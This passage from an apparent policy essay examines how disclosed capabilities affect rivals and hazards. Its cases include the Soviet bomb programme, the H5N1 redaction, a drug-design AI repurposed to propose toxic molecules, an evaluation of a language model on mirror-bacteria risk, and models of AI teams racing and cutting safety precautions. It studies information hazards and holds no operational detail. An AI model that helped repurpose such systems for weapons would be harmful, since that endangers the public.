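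The project measured how far able physicists could get using everything public, from the news of Hiroshima to the latest textbook. In terms of the three dates S, A and F, this is much closer to the case where the developer publishes a great deal than to the case where it announces a success and withholds the rest. The physicists were also not quite beginners. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of those with American doctorates.

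### Testing the effect under control

A cleaner experiment would give the same hard problem to two groups and tell only one of them that somebody had already solved it. A third group could be told this and also the general approach, which would separate the effect of knowing that a solution exists from the effect of knowing how to look for it. The main obstacle is finding a problem with a solution that experts accept but participants have never heard of, and publishing the experiment would make the problem unsuitable for later use. The groups would also have to be fairly large. If the news raised the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, a researcher would need about 93 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

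One recent study made use of a finding that was still secret. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. They warned that such cells could be catastrophic for other organisms. Nearly everybody had assumed otherwise, and all 43 scientists who wrote the report and its companion article had begun as sceptics. Before the report came out, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-wrote it, ran an experiment that he describes in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He asked twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, to predict what would happen if somebody released mirror bacteria.

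Ten participants, chosen at random, could use the web and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent language model from Anthropic. The other two had only the web. Everyone had an hour. Esvelt also questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, himself, while trying not to give away anything that would earn marks. He stopped each conversation after 15 minutes and submitted the model's own summary. Language models then marked all the answers against a scheme based on the report.

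| Who answered | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and the web | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with the web only | 43.5 |
| A magazine article from 2010, for comparison | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists means nothing because one group had only two people. The gap of more than 50 points between Esvelt's session with Sonnet and the ten biologists' sessions is much harder to dismiss as chance, but Esvelt is only one person, and he knew the report on which the marking scheme was based.

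Esvelt says the biologists mostly accepted the model's first claims, which were wrong, while he kept asking for examples and further reasoning and asked it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right. His persistence resembles the change of attitude that Wiener described, but it didn't help with Haiku, which kept giving the answer that mirror bacteria could not survive anywhere.

Yet Esvelt knew what the answer was, not only that one existed. He concedes that his score almost certainly benefited because he could avoid the irrelevant tangents that had probably distracted the biologists. He also says he can't rule out having leaked information through his questions, and can't be confident that he helped both models equally. Livermore's rule about written messages was meant to prevent this. The experiment therefore compares people who didn't know an answer existed with someone who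 knew what it was. To test an existence proof, it would also need a group of biologists who were told only that experts had found a serious danger in mirror bacteria, and who then had the same hour with the same model. It is too late to add that group for mirror bacteria, because the warning is now public and newer models may have been trained on the report.

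## How a demonstration moves money and priorities

Unlike the internees at Farm Hall, Soviet physicists had a government that could act on the news of the bomb. Although that government had been receiving secret reports on the Western bomb projects since 1941, it had given the physicists only one small laboratory before Hiroshima, and it gave them several hundred thousand workers afterward.

### Before and after Hiroshima

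In the autumn of 1941, a Soviet agent in London obtained a secret British report estimating that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The Soviet government did nothing with it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected disinformation.

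Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, according to *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg). The spies' reports suggested otherwise, and the Kremlin chose Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, to lead the work on a Soviet bomb. But the work stayed small. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001). A year later the uranium mines had 565 workers, and donkeys carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. Holloway estimates that the whole project involved about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer.

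On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a Special Committee under Beria, with power over every ministry the project needed, and a new directorate to manage the laboratories and plants. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the decree. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them prisoners. About a third of the 600,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe. Holloway notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2004) that the workforce was already in the hundreds of thousands by the late 1940s.

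In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for the laboratory, so the end of the war in Europe doesn't explain the Soviet programme's expansion after Hiroshima. Their request is the best evidence of what the programme would have looked like without the bombing, though peace would probably have freed more resources eventually.

The physicists also didn't suddenly learn something that made a larger programme possible. Kurchatov had read the British report in 1942 and clearly understood American progress. Stalin knew from his spies about the first American test in New Mexico in July 1945, but Shamberg writes that it was the bomb's use in war that made a tremendous impression on him. Hiroshima came only three weeks after the test, though, so nobody can say what Stalin would have done if the Americans had tested the bomb and never used it.

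Hiroshima did change the beliefs of the people who controlled the money. Carnegie Quarterly quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who said Beria had thought the enemy was trying to lure the country into huge spending on "work which had no future". The destruction of two cities, unlike an intelligence report, couldn't be faked. The earlier model of a laboratory deciding whether to start used a single belief, p, about whether the goal was reachable. In the Soviet Union, scientists and funders held separate beliefs. The scientists' p was already high, and Hiroshima raised the funders' p.

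It also raised the value of success. As Holloway describes him, Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger, and a Soviet bomb would end it even though it came second. In a patent race, by contrast, the runner-up may be left with little. If success is worth 300 instead of 100 to the laboratory in the model, the laboratory will start when it believes its chance of success is at least 11 per cent, rather than 33.

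In October 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told Congress that another great power starting with "no particular ideas" would need 5 to 20 years to build the bomb, depending on how "all-out" it went. His range implies that effort alone could save up to 15 years, although he was guessing and his estimates changed from month to month. Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets, chiefly the shortage of uranium and the ruined state of heavy industry, but hadn't counted on Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

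### Espionage and the Smyth Report

The Soviets also had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, acknowledged in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. He and a colleague wrote that the description had reached Soviet scientists in the second half of 1945. The design therefore arrived at about the same time as the money, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

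A second source was the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the project, which it released to the public on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report described the production sites and the basic physics of the weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). It also identified which methods of producing the explosive material had worked, including gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium-235 by passing uranium gas through very fine filters many times. Shamberg credits the report with leading the Soviets to choose gaseous diffusion as their main method of enriching uranium.

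This is clear evidence that route information can settle a choice, but choosing diffusion contributed little to the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. Kurchatov had made plutonium his main goal in 1943, with the help of intelligence but well before the Smyth Report. The diffusion plant's 56 cascades kept breaking down, and in 1948 it could enrich uranium only to 75 per cent, while the planned uranium bomb needed 94 per cent. The plutonium bomb came in 1949 and the first Soviet uranium bomb in 1951. Knowing that the Americans had made diffusion work gave Soviet engineers a reason to persist, but they still had to develop the filters themselves.

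Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union range from one year to twenty. Shamberg reports a common view that copying the American design saved a year. According to Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book, the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two or three years. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the American hydrogen bomb, wrote for the Hoover Institution that Fuchs and other spies had sped up Soviet research "maybe by three years, maybe by twenty years".

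The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The one-year figure is for the bomb's design, while Holloway's covers everything the spies supplied. The bomb also needed plutonium parts, which weren't ready until the beginning of August 1949, so even a perfect design in 1946 could not have led to an earlier test. Anyone who thinks the project was short of physics knowledge rather than uranium will give the spies more credit. Kurchatov reportedly said that 100 tons of uranium compounds found in Germany had saved a year on the first reactor, about as much time as Shamberg estimated the stolen design had saved.

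National pride matters too. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers and scientists in Russia argued bitterly about who had really made the Soviet bomb. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the underlying question was whether Russia was condemned to keep borrowing from the West.

Teller's estimate was long because he thought Soviet scientists faced heavy punishment for failure and so couldn't be adventurous unless they had information that made success probable. The argument is sensible, and the small model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a failed year brings a punishment of 20, on top of the usual cost of 10. The laboratory will then start only if it thinks the chance that the goal is reachable is above 83 per cent, up from 33 per cent without the punishment. A tested design would be very valuable to scientists in that position. Khariton said that,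 given the state of relations with the United States, using anything but the proven design for the first test would have been intolerable.

But twenty years is very hard to believe. Soviet scientists began experiments on a design of their own in the spring of 1948 and tested it in 1951. It was nearly half the weight of their copy of the American bomb and twice as powerful. They had learned from building the copy, so the 1951 test doesn't show exactly when they would have succeeded alone, but it fits Holloway's estimate of 1951 or 1952 much better than 1969.

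The hydrogen bomb is a clearer example of how a rival's progress can motivate a programme without giving it technical knowledge. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for the bomb, but they didn't contain a workable design, and Soviet scientists pursued one of them in vain until early 1954. President Truman's decision in January 1950 to go ahead with the weapon and the American test of November 1952 both made the Soviet effort more urgent, but Holloway reports evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the test. Soviet progress also motivated the Americans. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb had argued that the Soviets might be ahead because they had tested an atomic bomb so early.

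### Races between rivals who can see each other

Holloway's 2004 article reviews a history of the Soviet atomic industry by Arkadii Kruglov, who worked in it for many years. Kruglov shows that the demand for quick results led to environmental damage and neglect of workers' health and safety. Two theoretical papers examine whether competitors in a technology race generally take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

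In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's precaution is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The more hostile the teams are, the worse each one considers a rival's victory relative to a disaster.

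Take two teams whose skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and suppose each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

| What the teams know | Precaution the winner takes | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either team's skill | Full | 0% |
| Only their own skill | Half its skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | Equal to its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

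When both teams' skill levels are public, a leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows, because its rival will drop every precaution to catch up. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe, but one that is barely ahead can take almost no precautions if it wants to stay ahead. Small leads are more common than large ones in this example, so the average risk goes up. The paper finds more generally that information about capabilities, even a team's own, increases the danger.

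Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a more mixed conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a lead improves a competitor's chance of winning but needn't guarantee it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead brings a larger advantage, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can reduce or increase the danger. Competitors that discover a wide gap may compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut corners to win.

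The two papers agree that close rivals are dangerous, but disagree about whether telling rivals where they stand makes matters worse overall. Much of that disagreement depends on how far a small lead decides the race. In the first paper, a small lead decides it entirely. That seems too strong for most scientific models, since a company with the second-best system can still find users. It may be closer to the truth for a weapon or for an AI that gives its owner lasting control.

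Neither model captures what happened in Moscow in August 1945, because the teams in both are already racing and already believe that the technology is possible. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can go faster only by taking less care, whereas Stalin could also add several hundred thousand workers. Extra teams can increase the danger in that model, so an announcement that brings in a new competitor could raise the risk even if the existing teams learned nothing from it. The size of that effect depends on how many potential competitors have yet to be persuaded, which the model doesn't address.

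### AlphaGo and Chinese policy

The best-known example of an AI demonstration said to have influenced a government is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into spending more on science.

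Paul Mozur reported in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) that two professors who had advised the government said Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The professors were in a position to know, though people who want money for a field also have a reason to say so.

The match against Ke Jie came too late to explain a national plan published two months afterwards, which officials must have been drafting for some time. The match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible cause, but China already had an AI policy by then. In July 2015 the State Council had listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme for bringing digital technology into the rest of the economy. The legislature passed the national five-year plan, which also mentioned AI, on 16 March 2016, the day after the last game against Lee Sedol, so officials had written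 it before they could know the result. A three-year plan for AI followed in May 2016, but it carried out the Internet Plus policy.

AlphaGo therefore can't have given the Chinese government the idea of supporting AI, but it may well have persuaded senior officials to support it sooner and on a larger scale, as Hiroshima did for the existing Soviet bomb project. The evidence is weaker than in the Soviet case, where the request of May 1945 shows what the project's leaders wanted just before the news. The reports on AI that the White House published in October 2016 are another possible influence. Chinese officials who wanted to keep up with the United States could have taken those as a reason to act even if AlphaGo had lost.

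## When secrecy or a redacted result points the way

During the Second World War, at least one physicist guessed from the absence of new uranium research in journals that governments were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov had helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without an outside trigger. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he served in the air force and kept looking for new uranium research in his spare time. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, foreign publications had regularly carried articles on the subject before the war, and he soon noticed that they had disappeared. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret and so must be trying to build a bomb.

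Flyorov wrote to several scientists and officials. When Kurchatov, his former supervisor, didn't answer, he wrote to Stalin in 1942. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home.

A missing paper is evidence only if somebody would otherwise have published it. Suppose Flyorov at first put the chance that a Western country had a secret bomb programme at 10 per cent. Suppose also that papers would stop appearing 90 per cent of the time if there was a programme, and 10 per cent of the time if there wasn't, because physicists might lose interest or the war might send them to other work. The silence would then raise his estimate to 50 per cent. If papers had always been rare, so that silence was 80 per cent likely even without a programme, it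 would raise his estimate only to 11 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the inference worked for nuclear fission in 1942 and would work less well for a company. Isomorphic's silence about how IsoDDE works is weak evidence of anything, because a drug company would be as likely to keep a mundane method secret as a brilliant one.

### What the silence meant

Flyorov was right that the West was working on a bomb, but the silence had begun because physicists censored themselves, before the United States had decided to build one. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of one Soviet institute's part in the bomb project, date the disappearance of open papers on uranium to the middle of 1940. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, explains how the self-censorship came about. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New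 York, tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to hold back their results on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris kept publishing, partly because they found it hard to believe that everyone else would keep to such a pact, and the censorship became fairly complete only a year later.

Szilard's group was acting on a fear, and Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr, who reluctantly went along with the plan, both doubted that a bomb was likely. So Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that capable people took the idea seriously, but not that anybody had made it work. That is much weaker evidence than an existence proof, and similar knowledge had not persuaded the physicists at Farm Hall.

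Szilard had drawn a similar inference himself. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia University opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it said only that Joliot's experiments were secret. He had little doubt that they concerned fission. Joliot's group was indeed working on fission, but Weart points out that Joliot hadn't yet begun those experiments when the telegram's addressee left Paris, so it may have been about something else. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years and assumed that the secret concerned his own subject. A secret is most informative to someone who already has a short list of what it could be, though that person may also read too much into it.

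The American physicists had no plan for hiding the gap in the journals, such as continuing to print dull papers about uranium as decoys. The secrecy became news when Time reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, now came out once a month instead of twice. Shapin opens his review of Wellerstein's book with a joke from a fictional civil servant, who advises anyone with a secret to keep its existence secret too.

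It is much harder to show that Flyorov's inference brought the Soviet bomb forward. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Dyakov and Gurevich say nobody knows what became of the originals, although one letter reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science in the wartime government. By then Soviet spies had obtained the British report on the bomb. In its introduction to a letter from Kurchatov to Beria, the Wilson Center, an American research institute, credits both the scientists' prodding and the intelligence reports with the small programme that Stalin started in late 1942 and early 1943. At most, then, Flyorov helped to start that programme, not the vast one that followed Hiroshima.

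Open publication would not have kept the Soviet Union uninterested either. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the army to organise work on atomic energy for military purposes more than a year before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. Maslov based his case on recent research papers, most of them from abroad. Enough was in print by 1941 to alert a good physicist, and the halt in publication then alerted Flyorov.

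### Confirming a guess by trying to suppress it

Flyorov had to notice the secrecy for himself, whereas a public attempt at suppression makes it obvious to rivals. Bostrom argues that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is very valuable and invest more in exploring it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The example supports only part of his claim, because it shows that a ban can make people curious enough to buy a book, while a government deciding whether to fund a weapons programme has far more to lose from a wrong guess.

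In 1979 the United States government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing journalist Howard Morland's article on how he thought the hydrogen bomb worked. Everybody already knew that hydrogen bombs were feasible, but by objecting to Morland's drawings the government suggested that he had got the design roughly right, which is route information. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government had inadvertently leaked the secret.

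A censor's objection reveals more if the censor rarely objects to false claims. Suppose a reader thinks a journalist's guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and that the government would sue over 80 per cent of right guesses but only 5 per cent of wrong ones. A lawsuit then raises the chance that the guess is right to 80 per cent. The government could avoid this only by ignoring right guesses or by suing over wrong ones just as often, which would be hard to justify in court.

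### The H5N1 papers

A scientist who announces a dangerous result but withholds the method reveals that the result can be achieved and that someone well informed considers the details worth hiding.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious among mammals. H5N1 often killed the people it infected but did not spread reliably between people. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. Both had submitted papers by the time the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, took up the matter.

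In December 2011 the board asked the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. This would have revealed that the result was feasible while withholding most of the information about how to achieve it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) summarises the advice less exactly, as a recommendation not to publish.

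In March 2012 the board reversed itself. It judged that the revised manuscripts would not immediately enable misuse of the research. It also had new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, and nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and officials who needed them. The members backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, and both appeared in full that spring and summer.

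Even the original redaction would not have satisfied some opponents, who thought the scientists should never have done the work because it created a risk rather than dealing with an existing one. If merely knowing that H5N1 can become contagious among mammals is dangerous, the board acted too late, because Fouchier had told the Malta conference three months earlier. The finding was news because the virus had circulated for years without adapting to people, and some virologists had taken this as a sign that it couldn't.

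Whether the finding alone was a hazard depends on who might misuse it. A team skilled enough to repeat the work without the methods would probably include a virologist who had already thought of trying, though the news might remove a doubt about whether it could be done. An amateur could do little with either the finding or the full paper. The board's first recommendation makes most sense as a defence against a group between these two, which could follow published methods but not devise its own. Opponents who worried that publishing the viruses' sequences would make a malicious actor's task significantly easier had such a group in mind.

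Withholding the details also had a drawback that doesn't arise with a bomb. A contagious H5N1 could evolve naturally, and publishing less would make such an outbreak harder to monitor, even though publishing more would help people who might release a virus deliberately. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat nature as one of the "bad actors." By 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases of H5N1, 454 of them fatal, although mild cases are more likely to escape notice.

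Lewis and colleagues also think that trying to keep information secret at a late stage can backfire, because bad actors can learn from a public row which approaches experts fear most, and scientists who want fame or citations gain a reason to do alarming work. The H5N1 dispute made the two papers famous. Lewis and colleagues don't identify anyone with bad intentions whom the dispute attracted, though such a person would have had good reason to keep quiet.

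### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues used an AI model that normally designs drugs to propose toxic molecules instead. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. The group made none of the molecules. They published the result and the time it took as a warning, but chose to withhold operational detail.

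They published because they thought their field had overlooked the problem. They said they had never considered it themselves until the organisers of a conference on weapons threats asked them to speak about possible misuse. This supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. If specialists hadn't thought of it, a warning could make many of them more careful. But it could also give the idea to somebody else, just as the organisers' request had prompted this group to start work.

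Withholding the detail probably protected less than it would have with H5N1, because anyone already running such a model would need little beyond the idea. Others would first need the software and the training to use it.

Skeptics usually reply to the alarm that designing a poison was never the hard part, since existing chemical weapons are deadly enough and an attacker still has to make and deliver them. The review adds that nobody tested whether the new molecules were as toxic as the model predicted. It concludes that the experiment showed how easily somebody could redirect such a model, and that this is the danger even if the predictions were wrong. That seems a fair description of the result, but it leaves open how much a list of untested candidates would help anyone who couldn't already obtain a known poison.

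Urbina's group could have answered the doubters by making some of the molecules, but that would have been reckless. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that demonstrating a threat in practice, rather than describing it in theory, may add to the information hazard, and recommends taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological danger. A responsible warning will therefore often be less convincing than its author could have made it. Withholding that evidence helps limit what an attacker learns, but it also gives officials an excuse to ignore the warning.

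### The al-Qaeda memo

The most direct evidence that a warning can attract an attacker is an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when the enemy drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Lewis and colleagues make the stronger claim that American concern about bioterrorism "prompted" al-Qaeda to begin its own programme.

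The memo is a very clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because al-Zawahiri himself names the cause. But one memo can't show how often this happens, since groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing have left no memos saying so. It also can't show that events happened quite as he described them. He was trying to interest a colleague in the weapons, and the enemy's fear of them made a good argument. He might also have come across the idea without American help, because a Japanese sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 had been worldwide news.

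The warnings also included the claim that these weapons were easy to make. If that was exaggerated, the warnings may have led al-Qaeda to waste its time. There is no good evidence that the group ever produced a usable biological weapon.

Lewis and colleagues give an older example. In their account, Japan learned from the Geneva Protocol's public repudiation of biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and this inspired the Japanese programme of the Second World War. A prohibition can thus have the same effect as a warning. Two cases from such different organisations make the mechanism more believable, but in both the evidence is about why a programme began, and a programme may have several causes.

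### The case for speaking

A warning reaches people who could help prevent harm as well as those who might cause it. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised fears that someone could make a smallpox virus that escaped the vaccine. Some critics said the paper presented only a danger and should never have been published. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

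Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Other researchers at the same institution said anybody could have predicted the result. If they were right, a capable attacker would have learned little from the paper, though it may still have drawn attention to something few people had noticed. Lewis and colleagues think the bar for disclosure should be higher when the worst case is so catastrophic, even if the purpose is to raise the alarm.

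Withholding details can also make a mistake harder to discover. In 2013 scientists announced a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. Because no remedy was known, they were allowed to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, so the danger was much smaller than it had seemed. The cold fusion claim of 1989 was also mistaken, but many laboratories could try that experiment within weeks.

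Lewis and colleagues suggest deciding whether to disclose a discovery by asking how many adversaries there are and how likely each is to make it alone. Suppose there are three hostile states, each with a 90 per cent chance of finding out anyway. Publication adds an average of 0.3 informed adversaries, so the benefit to defenders can easily outweigh the harm. If there are instead 200 would-be terrorists, each with a 1 per cent chance, publication adds an average of 198, though most may lack the skill to use what they learn. Publishing an easy discovery can therefore be safe in the first case and dangerous in the second.

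Lewis and colleagues recommend considering the hazard before doing the research, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, silence may attract notice and a dispute may publicize the result. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 came close to following this advice. They spoke while such bacteria were still hypothetical, so their warning could influence which projects laboratories started and funders supported. Any future attacker could also learn from it that mirror bacteria might be worth pursuing, but it did not prove that anybody could make them.

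## Two protein models announced without their methods

Urbina's group withheld details because they feared misuse. DeepMind in 2020 and Isomorphic Labs in 2026 announced protein models without their methods for more ordinary reasons. DeepMind was still writing its AlphaFold 2 paper, and Isomorphic Labs wanted to keep an advantage in developing drugs. Many of their rivals worked in the open, so outsiders can follow what those rivals did next.

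### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

The organisers of CASP14, the 2020 blind assessment, announced its results on 30 November. CASP scores a prediction from 0 to 100 according to how many amino acids lie close to their true positions, and scientists generally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with an experimental result. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. In the overall ranking, which adds up how far each group's predictions beat the average, DeepMind came first with 244 points and David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 91.

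DeepMind promised a paper and meanwhile outlined the system in a conference talk and a blog post. According to the post, DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on about 170,000 public protein structures, with computing power equal to roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training). A university laboratory could tell that the data were free and the computing expensive but within reach.

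The talk gave away more about the route. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), who built RoseTTAFold in Baker's group, list five features that DeepMind had described at the conference in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, not from statistics computed from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate parts of a chain that are far apart.
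- It passed information back and forth between a representation of the sequences and a map of the distances between amino acids.
- It refined the three-dimensional coordinates directly, with a network designed to cope with a molecule in any orientation.
- DeepMind trained all the parts together, so that an error in the final coordinates could correct every layer.

The group didn't know how DeepMind had connected these parts, so it tried many arrangements. The best had three tracks, one each for the sequence, the distances and the coordinates, which exchanged information throughout. In DeepMind's outline, the coordinates came in only after the other two. Baker's group posted its results on 15 June 2021, 197 days after the CASP announcement. DeepMind's full paper and the final version of the RoseTTAFold paper both came out a month later, on 15 July.

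RoseTTAFold was much better than the Baker group's own entry in the contest but only approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group thought hardware might explain part of the gap, because it limited the size of the networks they could train. They also pointed out that DeepMind had used far more computing on each prediction.

They wrote that DeepMind's results had intrigued them and raised the question of whether anyone outside a leading AI company could do as well. A university group needs to know whether it can reach a goal with its own resources, and a success by one of the world's richest AI laboratories is only partial evidence that it can.

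The case is good evidence that an announcement shaped a rival's work, but the announcement included an outline of the method, so RoseTTAFold's improvement should not be credited entirely to the knowledge that high accuracy was possible. Baker's group had also been applying neural networks to the problem for years and would presumably have kept improving without DeepMind.

RoseTTAFold may in turn have influenced DeepMind's decision to release its code, since DeepMind had less to gain by withholding it once a free alternative existed. Three days after the RoseTTAFold preprint, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said on Twitter that DeepMind's full paper was under review and would come with open-source code. RoseTTAFold can't have prompted DeepMind to write the paper, which it had submitted on 11 May, five weeks before the preprint.

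### What Isomorphic Labs claimed and left out

Baker's group could have waited, because it knew that DeepMind would publish eventually. Isomorphic's rivals could not expect the company to publish its methods. It described IsoDDE in a 27-page technical report, Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), but Max Jaderberg told Scientific American that the company had no plans to reveal the "secret sauce".

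Isomorphic Labs claimed to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in predicting protein–ligand structures. Ligands are small molecules, including many drugs, that bind to proteins. A public test called Runs N' Poses sorts known protein–ligand structures by their similarity to structures that models have trained on. The claim applies to the least similar category, which matters because a drug company often wants to work on a protein or a kind of molecule that nobody has studied closely.

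Antibodies are proteins that bind to a particular target, the antigen, and many modern medicines are antibodies. Researchers often grade a predicted antibody–antigen structure with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted contact between the two matches the real one. A score of at least 0.23 counts as acceptable and one above 0.8 as high quality. On a set of 334 cases unlike the training data, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2.

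Isomorphic also claimed that IsoDDE predicted binding affinity, which is how strongly a molecule sticks to its target, better than any other deep-learning method on three public tests. It said the system could even beat physics-based simulations, which need an experimental structure of the protein to start from, and could find the pockets where a drug might bind using only the protein's amino acid sequence. Its example was cereblon, a protein that drug designers had believed for 15 years could be reached in essentially one way. Experimenters had recently found a second, hidden pocket, and IsoDDE located both. Isomorphic chose this example after the discovery, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction that somebody later confirmed.

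The report gave little information about how to achieve these results. Jaderberg called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts, but attributed the advance to a combination of computing, data and algorithms, which almost every AI system uses. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, gave slightly more detail about the data, saying that Isomorphic used public and synthetic data and would try to license more. Outsiders also could not submit a protein to IsoDDE and see the results.

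Isomorphic kept its methods secret for commercial reasons. It had deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis potentially worth billions of pounds, and it was developing drugs of its own. Its partners were paying for a system their competitors couldn't use. Publishing scores let the company advertise the system without giving it away, and may have helped attract staff and further partners.

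### Reactions

AlQuraishi, of the OpenFold project, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added, "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details." He evidently believed the result without being able to check it. A news report reposted by Patsnap Synapse said the system could put Isomorphic significantly ahead of the startups and researchers who had been copying and extending AlphaFold 3.

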